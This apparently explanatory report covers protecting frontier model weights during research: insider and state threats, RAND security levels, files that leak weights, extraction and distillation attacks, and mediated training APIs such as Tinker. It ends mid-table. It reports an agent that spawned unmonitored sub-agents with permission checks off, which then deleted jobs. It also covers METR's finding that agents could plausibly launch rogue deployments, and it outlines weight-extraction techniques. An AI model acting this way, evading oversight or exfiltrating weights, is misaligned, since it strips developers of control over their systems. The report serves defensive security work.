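# Secure research environments for frontier AI models: limiting access to weights while keeping research workable

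## What researchers do with model weights and who might steal them

A secure research environment for a frontier AI model is a set of technical controls and working rules that let researchers train, test and study the model but not take a copy. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. The controls mainly protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model anywhere. Protecting the weights is difficult because the usual tools of AI research also need to read them.

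### Weights, activations, gradients and checkpoints

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In simplified form, each layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a large table of weights *W*, applies a fixed function *f* and passes the result, *h = f(Wx)*, to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay the same. The last layer's output gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one.

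Training sets the weights. The model makes a prediction on a piece of text, and the training program computes a loss *L*, a single number for how far the prediction missed. The program then computes the gradient: for each weight *w*, the rate *∂L/∂w* at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, *w ← w − η ∂L/∂w*, where *η* sets the size of the step, and the cycle starts again on more text. Engineers save a copy of the weights at intervals, so that a hardware failure does not cost them the whole run. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and a late checkpoint is a working model in its own right. (Datasets, logs and stored activations can give away secrets too.)

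Some researchers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model arrives at its outputs, record its activations, alter them during the computation and see what changes.

### What a thief gains

The American research organisation RAND singled out the weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they condense everything expensive about a model into one file or set of files. The report cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together. By the same estimates, running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and a competent engineer may be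 able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. These prices are old, but training a model still costs far more than running a stolen copy.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Some of these, such as account checks, filters and monitoring of what users ask, run on the developer's servers and aren't part of the weights. Others, such as refusing dangerous requests, are trained into the model. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that anyone with the weights can fine-tune these trained guardrails away. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, calls a model closed if people can reach it only through controlled interfaces, and open-weight if anyone can download, run, fine-tune or inspect it. Stealing a closed model's weights gives the thief the same access that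 anyone has to an open-weight model.

An incident from April 2026 shows why unauthorized access to a model is less damaging to a developer than theft of its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password for programs, and used it on Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. Closing the access path was enough because nobody had taken the weights, whereas a developer can't cut off access to weights that have been copied.

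### The ordinary way of working

A researcher usually runs an experiment by writing a script that loads the model's weights from a checkpoint into a machine's memory. The researcher's account therefore needs permission to read the checkpoint, and in practice any account that can read the weights can also copy them. One more line in the script can write them to another disk or send them across the network. A terabyte, a plausible size for a frontier model at the time of RAND's report, takes under fifteen minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection. The machine can check which account made a request but not the purpose of the request, so an intruder who has taken over the account can do whatever the researcher can.

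Popular software for debugging and interpretability gives its users full access to the weights, RAND noted. Removing the copy command would not protect the weights. A researcher who can call a function that returns the weight at a given position can loop over every position and rebuild the file. A tool that runs the model with any loss function the researcher writes, and returns the loss, can leak weights in a similar way, since the "loss" could be a number read from the weights.

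Researchers also make extra copies of weights for convenience. Thiergart (2025) co-leads an industry task force on protecting models from the most capable states. In her May 2025 talk, *Security*, she said that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own laptops, though she expected companies to move them back into data centres.

### Intruders, insiders and agents

Outside thieves often get in through an employee. In RAND's example, attackers breached LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, through media software on an employee's personal computer, using a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. In a separate case at an AI company, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. An intruder who gets into a researcher's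 account can use that researcher's access to the weights, without a special attack.

Insiders already have the access that an intruder would need to gain. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gave the example of a company that has 50 employees who can read the weights and is 98% sure of each. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The 98% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the calculation treats the employees as independent of one another. At 99.9%, the chance of a leak falls to about 5%. Whatever the figure, the risk grows with every person added. An insider may also leak the weights without meaning harm. RAND warns that a recruiter for a foreign intelligence service can pose as anyone and fit the story to the employee's convictions, for example by telling someone who wants slower AI progress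 that a leak would help slow it.

The newest addition to the list is AI agents, models that run commands, edit files and start jobs on their own. Employees now launch them from their own working environments, and an agent working through an employee's account can reach any file the account can. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that small prototypes occasionally ran in these environments without further supervision, though usually with restricted permissions, and that most users of its coding agent approved code changes and simple commands automatically.

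An accident shows what this can lead to. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's later disclosures, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring covered none of these agents, and people discovered the deletion because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

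For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR studied whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately misbehave. METR concluded, as stated in its *Progress Report* (2026), that such agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A rogue deployment need not involve copying weights, since the agents could run on the company's own machines. Anthropic reported in February that it had detected no incident that could conceivably stem from an AI pursuing a seriously misaligned goal.

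Thiergart argued that developers should treat their models as a new type of insider threat. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which deals with government agencies, goes further and says the risks from models and from staff may be functionally indistinguishable. This seems right for access controls, because a machine that will not release the weights to an account will not release them to an agent using that account. It is less convincing for the rest of a normal insider-threat programme, because background checks and the threat of prosecution work on people and have no obvious counterpart for an agent.

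### RAND's scale, and where companies stand on it

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. Four categories are familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, exploiting flaws in the access system, and finding forgotten copies that bypass it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and bribing and extorting staff. Strong defences against one category do not make up for weak ones against another. The experts scored how feasible each attack was for five grades of attacker. RAND then defined five security levels, each of which describes the protection needed to hold off one grade.

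| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of access to weights, for example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Only relevant groups of employees have access, and a log records each use |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Weights stay on servers and off laptops; the whole relevant development team may still have access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Even authorised users work through interfaces that hinder copying |
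| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervised physical access for everyone |

The step from SL2 to SL3 is the important one for researchers, because SL3 adds insiders to the threats a company must defend against and ends direct reading of the weights. At that step, RAND mainly advises companies to reduce the number of people with access to the weights and to harden the interfaces the remaining people use. RAND argues that most uses of a model do not require free reading of all its weights, so a good interface can reduce the tradeoff between security and productivity.

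All of this rests on the judgement of experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Opinions there ranged from thinking SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. They disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

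Companies do not publish where they stand on this scale. Thiergart's informed guess in May 2025 was that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. In February 2026, Anthropic stated that it aimed to protect its strongest models against most attackers outside governments, and listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a second employee's approval for access to weights. It placed states with novel methods of attack and "sophisticated insiders" out of scope. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by access rather than skill, so the term covers any insider who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A researcher doing ordinary work fits that description. On this account, Anthropic had many of the measures in RAND's SL3 but did not claim SL3's protection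 against the insiders most relevant to this report.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, is protected against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attacks. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 safety policy, reports that Anthropic nonetheless recommends industry-wide protection against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4 as the security level. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and a year later Thiergart thought the industry was off track to reach it.

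### A ladder of access

Several arrangements give researchers more access than a chat window but less than a readable checkpoint. RAND outlined three in its SL3 benchmark: researchers could call reviewed functions that are hard to abuse, run their own code freely with a tight limit on output, or run it freely on an isolated network. The benchmark would allow at most 100 people to have output-limited access, 50 to have isolated-network access, and 20 to be able to copy the weights. The table adds the gated job, in which other people or automated checks stand between the researcher's code and the model. The table's order is approximate, since a carelessly designed interface can leak more than a well-guarded machine.

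| Access | What the researcher can do | What stands in the way of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Send text and read replies | Only text comes out |
| Mediated API | Call a fixed set of operations, such as fine-tuning or reading chosen activations | Security staff have vetted each operation for ways to extract weights |
| Gated job | Submit code for someone else's system to run | Review of the code beforehand and of the results afterwards |
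| Own code in a confined environment | Run any code next to the weights | A cap on outgoing data, or a room with no connection to the outside |
| Raw weight access | Run any code on a machine that can read the weights | Trust, logs and the fear of being caught |

Any of the first three can be built on top of a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that holds the weights and runs only approved, signed code.

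## Which files besides the final weights need protection

A weight enclave keeps the weights in only if no file outside it contains them. Training and research produce many files that contain weights, some of them with names that don't indicate it. Other files let a thief rebuild part of a model, or train a rival to it, without access to the original. RAND left architecture, training data and source code out of its 2024 report, partly because an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard for the top of RAND's scale, counts research, software, inputs and outputs as critical assets alongside the models.

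The sizes in the table are calculated for a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights of two bytes each, or one terabyte in total. The model has 100 layers, passes 16,384 numbers per token from one layer to the next, and has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Artifact | What a thief gains | Does it reveal the weights? | Rough size | Who needs it daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate or base checkpoint | A working model, or one that more training can finish | It is a set of weights | 1 TB | Training teams |
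| Compressed copy | Nearly the same model in a smaller file | Yes, approximately | 250–500 GB in ordinary use | Engineers who run models for users |
| Distilled copy (a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers) | Some of the larger model's skills, cheap to run | No, it has weights of its own | Often a few GB to hundreds of GB | Product and evaluation teams |
| LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model) | The fine-tuned behaviour, if the thief has the base model | Only the change | About 2 GB | Fine-tuning and safety researchers |
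| Full difference between two checkpoints | The newer model, if the thief has the older one | Yes, in combination | Up to 1 TB | Training teams |
| Optimizer state (the training program's running record for each weight) | The weights and the means to continue training | Usually yes | 6 TB | Training engineers |
| Gradients | Traces of the training text | Only as a long series, with a checkpoint | 1 TB per step | Training engineers, some interpretability researchers |
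| Activations and caches | Private text, and sometimes single layers | Sometimes in part | About 3 MB per token | Interpretability researchers |
| Output probabilities | The last layer, and better material for distillation | One layer | 200 KB per token | Evaluation and distillation researchers |
| Interpretability tools | A guide to the model's internal features | No | 30 KB to tens of GB | Interpretability researchers |
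| Training data and reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) | Material for training a rival | No | 10 TB or more | Data and reinforcement learning teams |
| Reasoning traces (text a model writes before its answer) | Worked examples for a rival to learn from | No | Kilobytes each | Evaluation and monitoring researchers |
| Code, configurations and experiment logs | The methods | No | Kilobytes to gigabytes | Almost everyone |

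### Files that contain the weights

Optimizer state is the easiest of these to overlook. The optimizer is the part of the training program that uses gradients to update the weights. Adam, a very common optimizer, stores two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Most large training runs mainly use 16-bit arithmetic to save memory. Rounding at that precision would erase small updates, so the optimizer also stores a 32-bit copy of every weight.

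*TierCheck* (2026), a paper on saving checkpoints, puts the model at 2 bytes per weight and the optimizer's three sets of numbers at a combined 12 bytes per weight. A full checkpoint therefore takes 14 bytes per weight, seven times the size of the 16-bit model, and *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio. The optimizer file contains a copy of the weights at higher precision than the model file, so an access rule that covers only files labelled "model" does not protect the weights from theft.

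The running averages also have some value to a thief who wants to continue training the model. *LLMTailor* reports that training resumed without them can show large spikes. A thief who only wants to run the model can leave them behind and steal just a seventh of the checkpoint.

A base checkpoint is a model that has finished its main training on text but not the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It is awkward to use as it stands, but it has no refusal training for a thief to undo. Such copies tend to pile up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study from July 2026 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al.), lists old training checkpoints and abandoned code repositories among the less secure copies where secrets may survive.

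Engineers also compress models by storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their full size, and a thief can compress them further, because the stolen file doesn't have to run until the thief restores it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They split each layer's weights into small groups, sorted similar groups into clusters, and stored only the cluster each group belonged to. They repeated this on the remaining error up to four times, then rebuilt the model and trained it a little more to repair the damage.

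One experiment compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, to 1.15 bits per weight. The reported compression is sixteenfold, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to fourteen. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, and accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam fell by 1.6%. Random weights given the same repair did no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file. At that ratio, a terabyte of weights would shrink to about 70 gigabytes.

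Brown and colleagues also discuss hundredfold compression, but with less evidence. They found that the compressed weights of larger models stayed numerically close to the originals, which suggests that larger models compress better. This doesn't show that a working model can be restored from a file compressed a hundredfold. When they compressed a 7-billion-weight model to 1.52 bits per weight and gave it much less repair, it scored 48.5% on the same exam, compared with 34.0% for a leading standard method.

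### Adapters, gradients and activations

A LoRA adapter keeps the original weight table *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin tables to it, giving *W′ = W + BA*. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d × r* and *A* is *r × k*, where *r* is a small number the researcher picks. The adapter holds *r(d + k)* numbers instead of *dk*. If *d* and *k* are both 16,384 and *r* is 16, the adapter holds 1/512 as many numbers as *W*.

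An adapter can't run without its base model, but it is valuable to someone who already has that model. If the base model is open-weight, the adapter is the only secret part. The full difference between two checkpoints works the same way, though it isn't stored as thin matrices. Someone who stole last month's weights needs only the difference to reconstruct this month's, which is a good reason to keep guarding old checkpoints.

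Gradients take up about as much space as the weights, since training programs usually hold both in 16 bits, as *GoCkpt* (2025) describes. A single gradient reveals little about the weights. For a layer that computes *y = Wx*, the gradient for *W* is *δxᵀ*, where *δ* is the gradient for *y*. This expression contains the input *x* but not *W*, so a gradient mainly exposes the text that the model was training on.

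A complete series of gradients is more dangerous. Under the simple update rule, the final weights equal an earlier checkpoint minus *η* times the sum of all later gradients. Adam makes the calculation longer, but a thief with the saved optimizer state could still do it. But at a terabyte per step, copying the finished weights would be far easier. In practice, the risk matters when training is spread over several sites, because the sites have to exchange their updates. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of exchanging them once a day on encrypted physical media. Those disks would need much the same protection as the weights, since they would carry a day's changes to the model.

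Activations can reveal the text a user or researcher entered, and so can a cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Activations can also reveal weights. Suppose someone records the inputs *X* and outputs *Y* of a single multiplication, *Y = WX*, for as many linearly independent inputs as the weight matrix *W* has columns. They can then calculate *W = YX⁻¹*, apart from rounding errors. In the imagined model, this takes 16,384 tokens, or about 25 pages of text.

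Interpretability researchers often record only the activations between layers. Each layer contains several matrix multiplications separated by nonlinear steps, so simple inversion can't recover the weights from those recordings. The risk therefore depends on which points researchers may read, as well as on the amount of data, which is large enough to be a difficulty in itself. If an interface lets users read any point, anyone who records the inputs and outputs of the right multiplications can recover whole layers.

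The tools that these researchers train on activations are much less sensitive. A probe, which detects one property such as whether the model treats a statement as true, may be a single list of 16,384 numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many recognisable features, would take about 65 gigabytes for a million features in one layer. Neither contains the model's weights. A thief who already had the weights could use such tools to find the features involved in refusing requests, but could also remove refusals by fine-tuning the model without these tools.

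### How output probabilities reveal a layer

A language model's internal state after reading a prompt *p* is a list *g(p)* of *h* numbers. A final weight table *W*, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, converts this list into one score per token, *z = W g(p)*, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities. A model may choose among 100,000 tokens while its internal state has only a few thousand numbers. The 100,000 scores can't vary freely because every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same *h* columns of *W*.

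Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They sent a model many random prompts and stacked the resulting lists of scores into a table *Q*. Once there were more lists than the model's width *h*, each new list was a combination of the earlier ones, so they could find *h* from the point where this began. A standard matrix decomposition of *Q* then gave them *WG*, the last layer *W* multiplied by an unknown *h × h* table *G*. They tested the method on six open models and found *h* to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, and that model turned out to make effective use of only 757 dimensions.

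The researchers knew of no commercial interface that returned full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could reconstruct the whole list by raising a few tokens at a time into the top five and correcting for the increase.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes how researchers, with OpenAI's permission, extracted the last layers of two older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. This confirmed for the first time that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers extracted only the widths, for $200 and $800, and kept them secret at OpenAI's request. They estimated that extracting the full last layers would have cost $2,000 and $8,000.

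OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, making the attack harder or more expensive. The researchers had suggested defences such as removing the score adjustment, forbidding its use together with probabilities, adding noise, and limiting the number of such queries. Hiding the probabilities doesn't fully prevent the attack if users can still adjust scores, because one variant worked from the chosen token alone, using about 3.7 queries per score.

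Still, the attack took only a small share of the weights. The last layer of the imagined model would hold 1.6 billion of its 500 billion weights, about 0.3%, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it. Earlier attacks had copied entire networks, but only small and simple ones.

The attack matters more inside a company than these figures suggest. Staff who evaluate or distill models may have access to the complete lists of scores, which no public interface offered. They could then skip the step of reconstructing the lists and would need only slightly more than *h* prompts. An internal interface should therefore return full scores only to researchers whose work depends on them.

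### Distillation as a route around weight protection

A thief can get much more out of a model's outputs by training another model on them. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions and a developer trains a "student" model on the answers. The student has its own weights, so protecting the teacher's weights does not prevent distillation. Output probabilities add information about the answers the teacher nearly gave, and reasoning traces show the steps it took. All of this data is compact, with a billion tokens of English text taking up roughly four gigabytes, so a thief can get outputs past a limit on outgoing data far more easily than weights.

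Sometimes a few thousand of a model's answers are enough to be useful for training another model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train a 72-billion-weight model from Alibaba.

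In the September 2026 advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns …*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, partly through intermediaries that hid who was asking. They list extracting reasoning traces among the advanced tactics and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

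The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1, one of the models it supposedly trained this way, in early 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the mismatch, but the list is weak evidence about which models DeepSeek distilled to train each of its own.

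China rejected the accusation the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson called on the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026).

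The US and Chinese governments disagree mainly about whether distillation is wrong and how much it has helped Chinese models catch up, rather than whether it happens. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Stolen weights would, so weights are still worth protecting even though distillation is possible.

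Companies have to watch the outputs of their unreleased models, which outsiders cannot query. An evaluation log containing such a model's reasoning traces could be worth more to a rival than any output sold to customers. The advisory's remedies suit customers better than staff. One remedy is to subtly alter the answers given to suspicious accounts, which would ruin experiments if a company did it to its own researchers.

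### Data, code and methods

Training data comes partly from public sources or commercial sellers, so a thief may be able to get much of it elsewhere. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4 was trained on more than ten terabytes of data. Reinforcement learning environments are often harder to obtain, because developers build or commission many of them for their own models. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could use either to poison a model or plant a backdoor, so both need protection against tampering as well as theft.

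Code, configurations and experiment logs contain the methods used to develop a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one ready-to-use model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

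The study lists 44 ways of stealing insights. Most come from RAND's earlier list of ways to steal weights, but six are new, including drawing secrets out of an employee in friendly conversation, looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, and learning from former employees. The list also covers AI tools, since a coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may suggest a secret technique to a programmer who doesn't have permission to see it.

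A company can't lock up an insight the way it can lock up a weights file, because the same insight exists in several places. A training recipe may be in the code, a design document, a chat thread and the memories of the people who use it, many of whom need it for their daily work. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very short. Participants in the study's workshop thought the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

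Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, around compartments that limit how much any one person or system holds. Their example is a researcher who prepares training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on it. At ISL1, she opens the other team's repository and reads the recipe. At ISL2, her manager asks for her, and she receives a summary. At ISL3, the compartments have code names, a colleague with clearance writes a version without the secret details, and a monitoring system logs the transfer. ISL4 adds a second approval, separate encryption keys and a hidden mark that would trace a leak back to her. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and she receives the summary on a physical device that two people have handled together.

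The insight levels correspond to the same grades of attacker as RAND's levels for weights, but a company may aim for a different level for each, such as the study's example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. That combination looks like a sensible starting point for a company that wants to keep research workable, because the upper insight levels restrict conversation, travel and remote work as well as computers. The insight levels are based on a literature review and the judgement of 20 experts, gathered mainly through a workshop in May 2025. Nobody has tested the levels against real attackers, and the experts disagreed about whether the higher ones justified the lost productivity.

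### Whether early checkpoints and small models are safe to leave open

Much research could go on as before if a company could let all its researchers freely read early checkpoints and small models. RAND offers some support for this, since it excludes models whose weights nobody judges critical and sees no point in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public. Stealing a small model gives a thief nothing new if a team trained it by published methods on public data and it performs no better than one anyone can download.

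How early a checkpoint comes in training is a poor guide to how much protection it needs. Stealing a checkpoint from 60% of the way through a run saves the thief about 60% of the computing, and the checkpoint may be even closer to the finished model in ability, because a model improves quickly at first and slowly later. If the run is much larger than the last one, its halfway checkpoint may match the company's previous flagship. Companies are also unlikely to run a full set of danger tests on every checkpoint. RAND suggests that strict measures could apply by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed.

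Small models can also need protection. A model that a company distilled from its best one may have the skills the company wants to protect, while being easier to steal and cheaper to run. A small model may also be dangerous because of what it learned, for instance if researchers trained it on hazardous biological data to study the risk.

Small models can also reveal a developer's methods. Developers test new recipes on small models before an expensive run, so a folder of trial runs with their configurations and results can show a rival which ideas worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the weights alone may reveal part of this.

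A workable rule would classify models by their measured ability and the methods and data used to build them, with little regard for size or date. Researchers could then have direct access to the weights of a small model built from public methods and data, but could use a distilled model of the same size only through an interface.

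## Running and training models through an interface

With a mediated API, the weights stay on machines that researchers can't log in to, and a program on those machines carries out a fixed set of operations at the researchers' request. The simplest interfaces run a model and return its answers. Newer ones also let researchers train a model with algorithms they write themselves.

### Shared inference servers

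Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. On a shared inference server, one team keeps the model running and everyone else sends it requests over the network. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation*, the manual for a commercial service, describes a typical request. The researcher sends the prompt as a list of token numbers, along with the number of answers wanted, their maximum length, how random they should be, and any text that should end an answer. The server returns the tokens of each answer and can include the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token.

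The server can log the account, the prompt and the answer before it releases anything. When researchers load the weights and run the model with their own code, the company can't be sure that any of this is recorded. This is one of the risks described in Redwood Research's October 2025 blog post *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*. (AI control is the study of preventing harm from AI systems that may be untrustworthy.) Researchers with the weights could also fine-tune a model privately and use it without leaving a record.

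Researchers seem to have accepted shared servers readily. Redwood Research describes them as "thrilled" to use one instead of hosting models themselves, though it gives no survey or figures. The likely reason is convenience. A frontier model may need many GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, just to fit in memory. Somebody has to start it and restart it after failures, and one researcher's prompts would leave most of the chips idle. People who only need a model's answers, such as those running standard evaluations, also lose very little by using a shared server. Thinking Machines made its service compatible with OpenAI's public interface, according to its *Tinker* announcement of December 2025, so software written for one should need few changes to work with the other.

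Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same approach for applications built on a model, which should reach the weights only through a narrow API that engineers have hardened against break-ins. A narrow API offers few operations, which leaves fewer places for a flaw. The paper compares it to the safe proxies of cloud companies, programs that stand between engineers and live systems and pass on only permitted commands. Because an attacker can slowly extract information about the weights through ordinary queries, the paper also suggests detecting such attempts at the interface and limiting the rate of queries if the threat proves realistic.

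Shah and colleagues also want fewer people to have unilateral access to weights. They write that this requires developers to have interfaces that support standard machine learning workflows. An inference server supports only some of these workflows because it never changes the model.

### From fixed fine-tuning to Tinker

Companies have long let customers fine-tune models without giving them the weights. In a fixed fine-tuning service, such as those OpenAI has offered, the customer uploads training data and the provider trains the model with its own algorithm. This protects the weights but is of little use to a researcher studying training algorithms. Redwood Research had assumed that researchers who could train a model directly would not want to use such a service.

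Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched a more flexible service called Tinker in October 2025. Instead of offering whole training runs, Tinker splits training into small operations, which the researcher's own program can call in any order:

- **Create an adapter.** The service attaches a new LoRA adapter to a model on its machines.
- **`forward_backward`.** The service runs the model on the researcher's data, computes the loss, and adds the resulting gradients to a running total.
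- **`optim_step`.** The service uses the accumulated gradients to update the adapter.
- **`sample`.** The service generates text from the model with the adapter attached.

Other operations save and load the adapter. Together, these operations are enough for most common post-training methods, because those methods differ mainly in their data, scoring and loss function. The researcher's program can run on an ordinary computer without a GPU.

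Tinker's first users did quite different things with it. Thinking Machines reported at the launch that a Princeton team had trained models to prove theorems and a Stanford chemistry group had trained one on chemical reasoning. Berkeley's SkyRL group ran its own reinforcement learning loop with several agents that used tools over many turns. Redwood Research trained a 32-billion-weight model on AI control tasks. But academic groups like these often have to find and manage their own GPUs, so their interest doesn't show that researchers with direct access to a company's models would switch. Redwood Research expects those researchers to switch, but it had early access to Tinker and let Thinking Machines use its name in the announcement.

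Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In July 2026 it added Inkling, Thinking Machines' first model of its own (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). The November 2026 version of Thinking Machines' *What's new* page lists a successor, Inkling 2 Small, with 594 billion weights, of which 17 billion are active at a time. The largest model available is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Several models accept images, and users can store 100 gigabytes or 100 checkpoints for free, whichever limit they reach first.

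Tinker's record is evidence that people can do research through such an interface. But it is little evidence of how well the interface would prevent theft, because Tinker serves open-weight models and nobody has much reason to break into it to steal their weights.

### What an adapter saves

Tinker trains adapters only. With an adapter's two thin tables *B* and *A* added to the frozen table *W*, a layer computes

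*y = W′x = (W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)*.

Tinker sets the rank *r*, the width of the thin tables, to 32 by default. In the hypothetical 500-billion-weight model, a single table *W* has 16,384² = 268,435,456 weights. *B* and *A* together have 2 × 16,384 × 32 = 1,048,576, or 1/256 as many. If every table had this shape, a complete adapter would have about 1.95 billion weights and take up 3.9 gigabytes at two bytes each.

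The saving is larger during training, when each trained weight takes about 14 bytes, including its optimizer state. Ten researchers who each trained the whole model would need 70 terabytes in total. With adapters, they could share one frozen copy of the model, which takes a terabyte, and each would need only about 27 gigabytes more.

Researchers can share the computation too. Because *W* is the same for everyone, the machines can compute *Wx* for many researchers' inputs together, then add each person's own *B(Ax)*. Moritz and Griggs (2025), writing with the SkyRL team, point out that a training system built this way resembles an inference system that also supports backward passes. A company that already runs a shared inference server would therefore be extending a kind of system it knows.

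Whether adapters are good enough depends on the experiment. Thinking Machines reports that LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and on small sets of examples, but significantly worse on large ones, such as billions of tokens of further general training. As a very rough rule, an adapter needs at least one weight per token in the answers it learns from, so the limit for the adapter above would be about two billion tokens. The company sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in the comparison, though it does state where the method falls short.

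### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Thinking Machines' tutorial *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trains an 8-billion-weight model this way on school mathematics problems. At each training step, the model writes eight answers to each of 16 problems.

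| Stage | On the researcher's machine | Beside the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Picks 16 problems and turns them into tokens | Saves the current adapter and loads it for sampling |
| `sample` | Sends the 16 prompts | Generates 128 answers and returns their tokens and log-probabilities |
| Grade | Gives each answer 1 if its final number is right and 0 if not | – |
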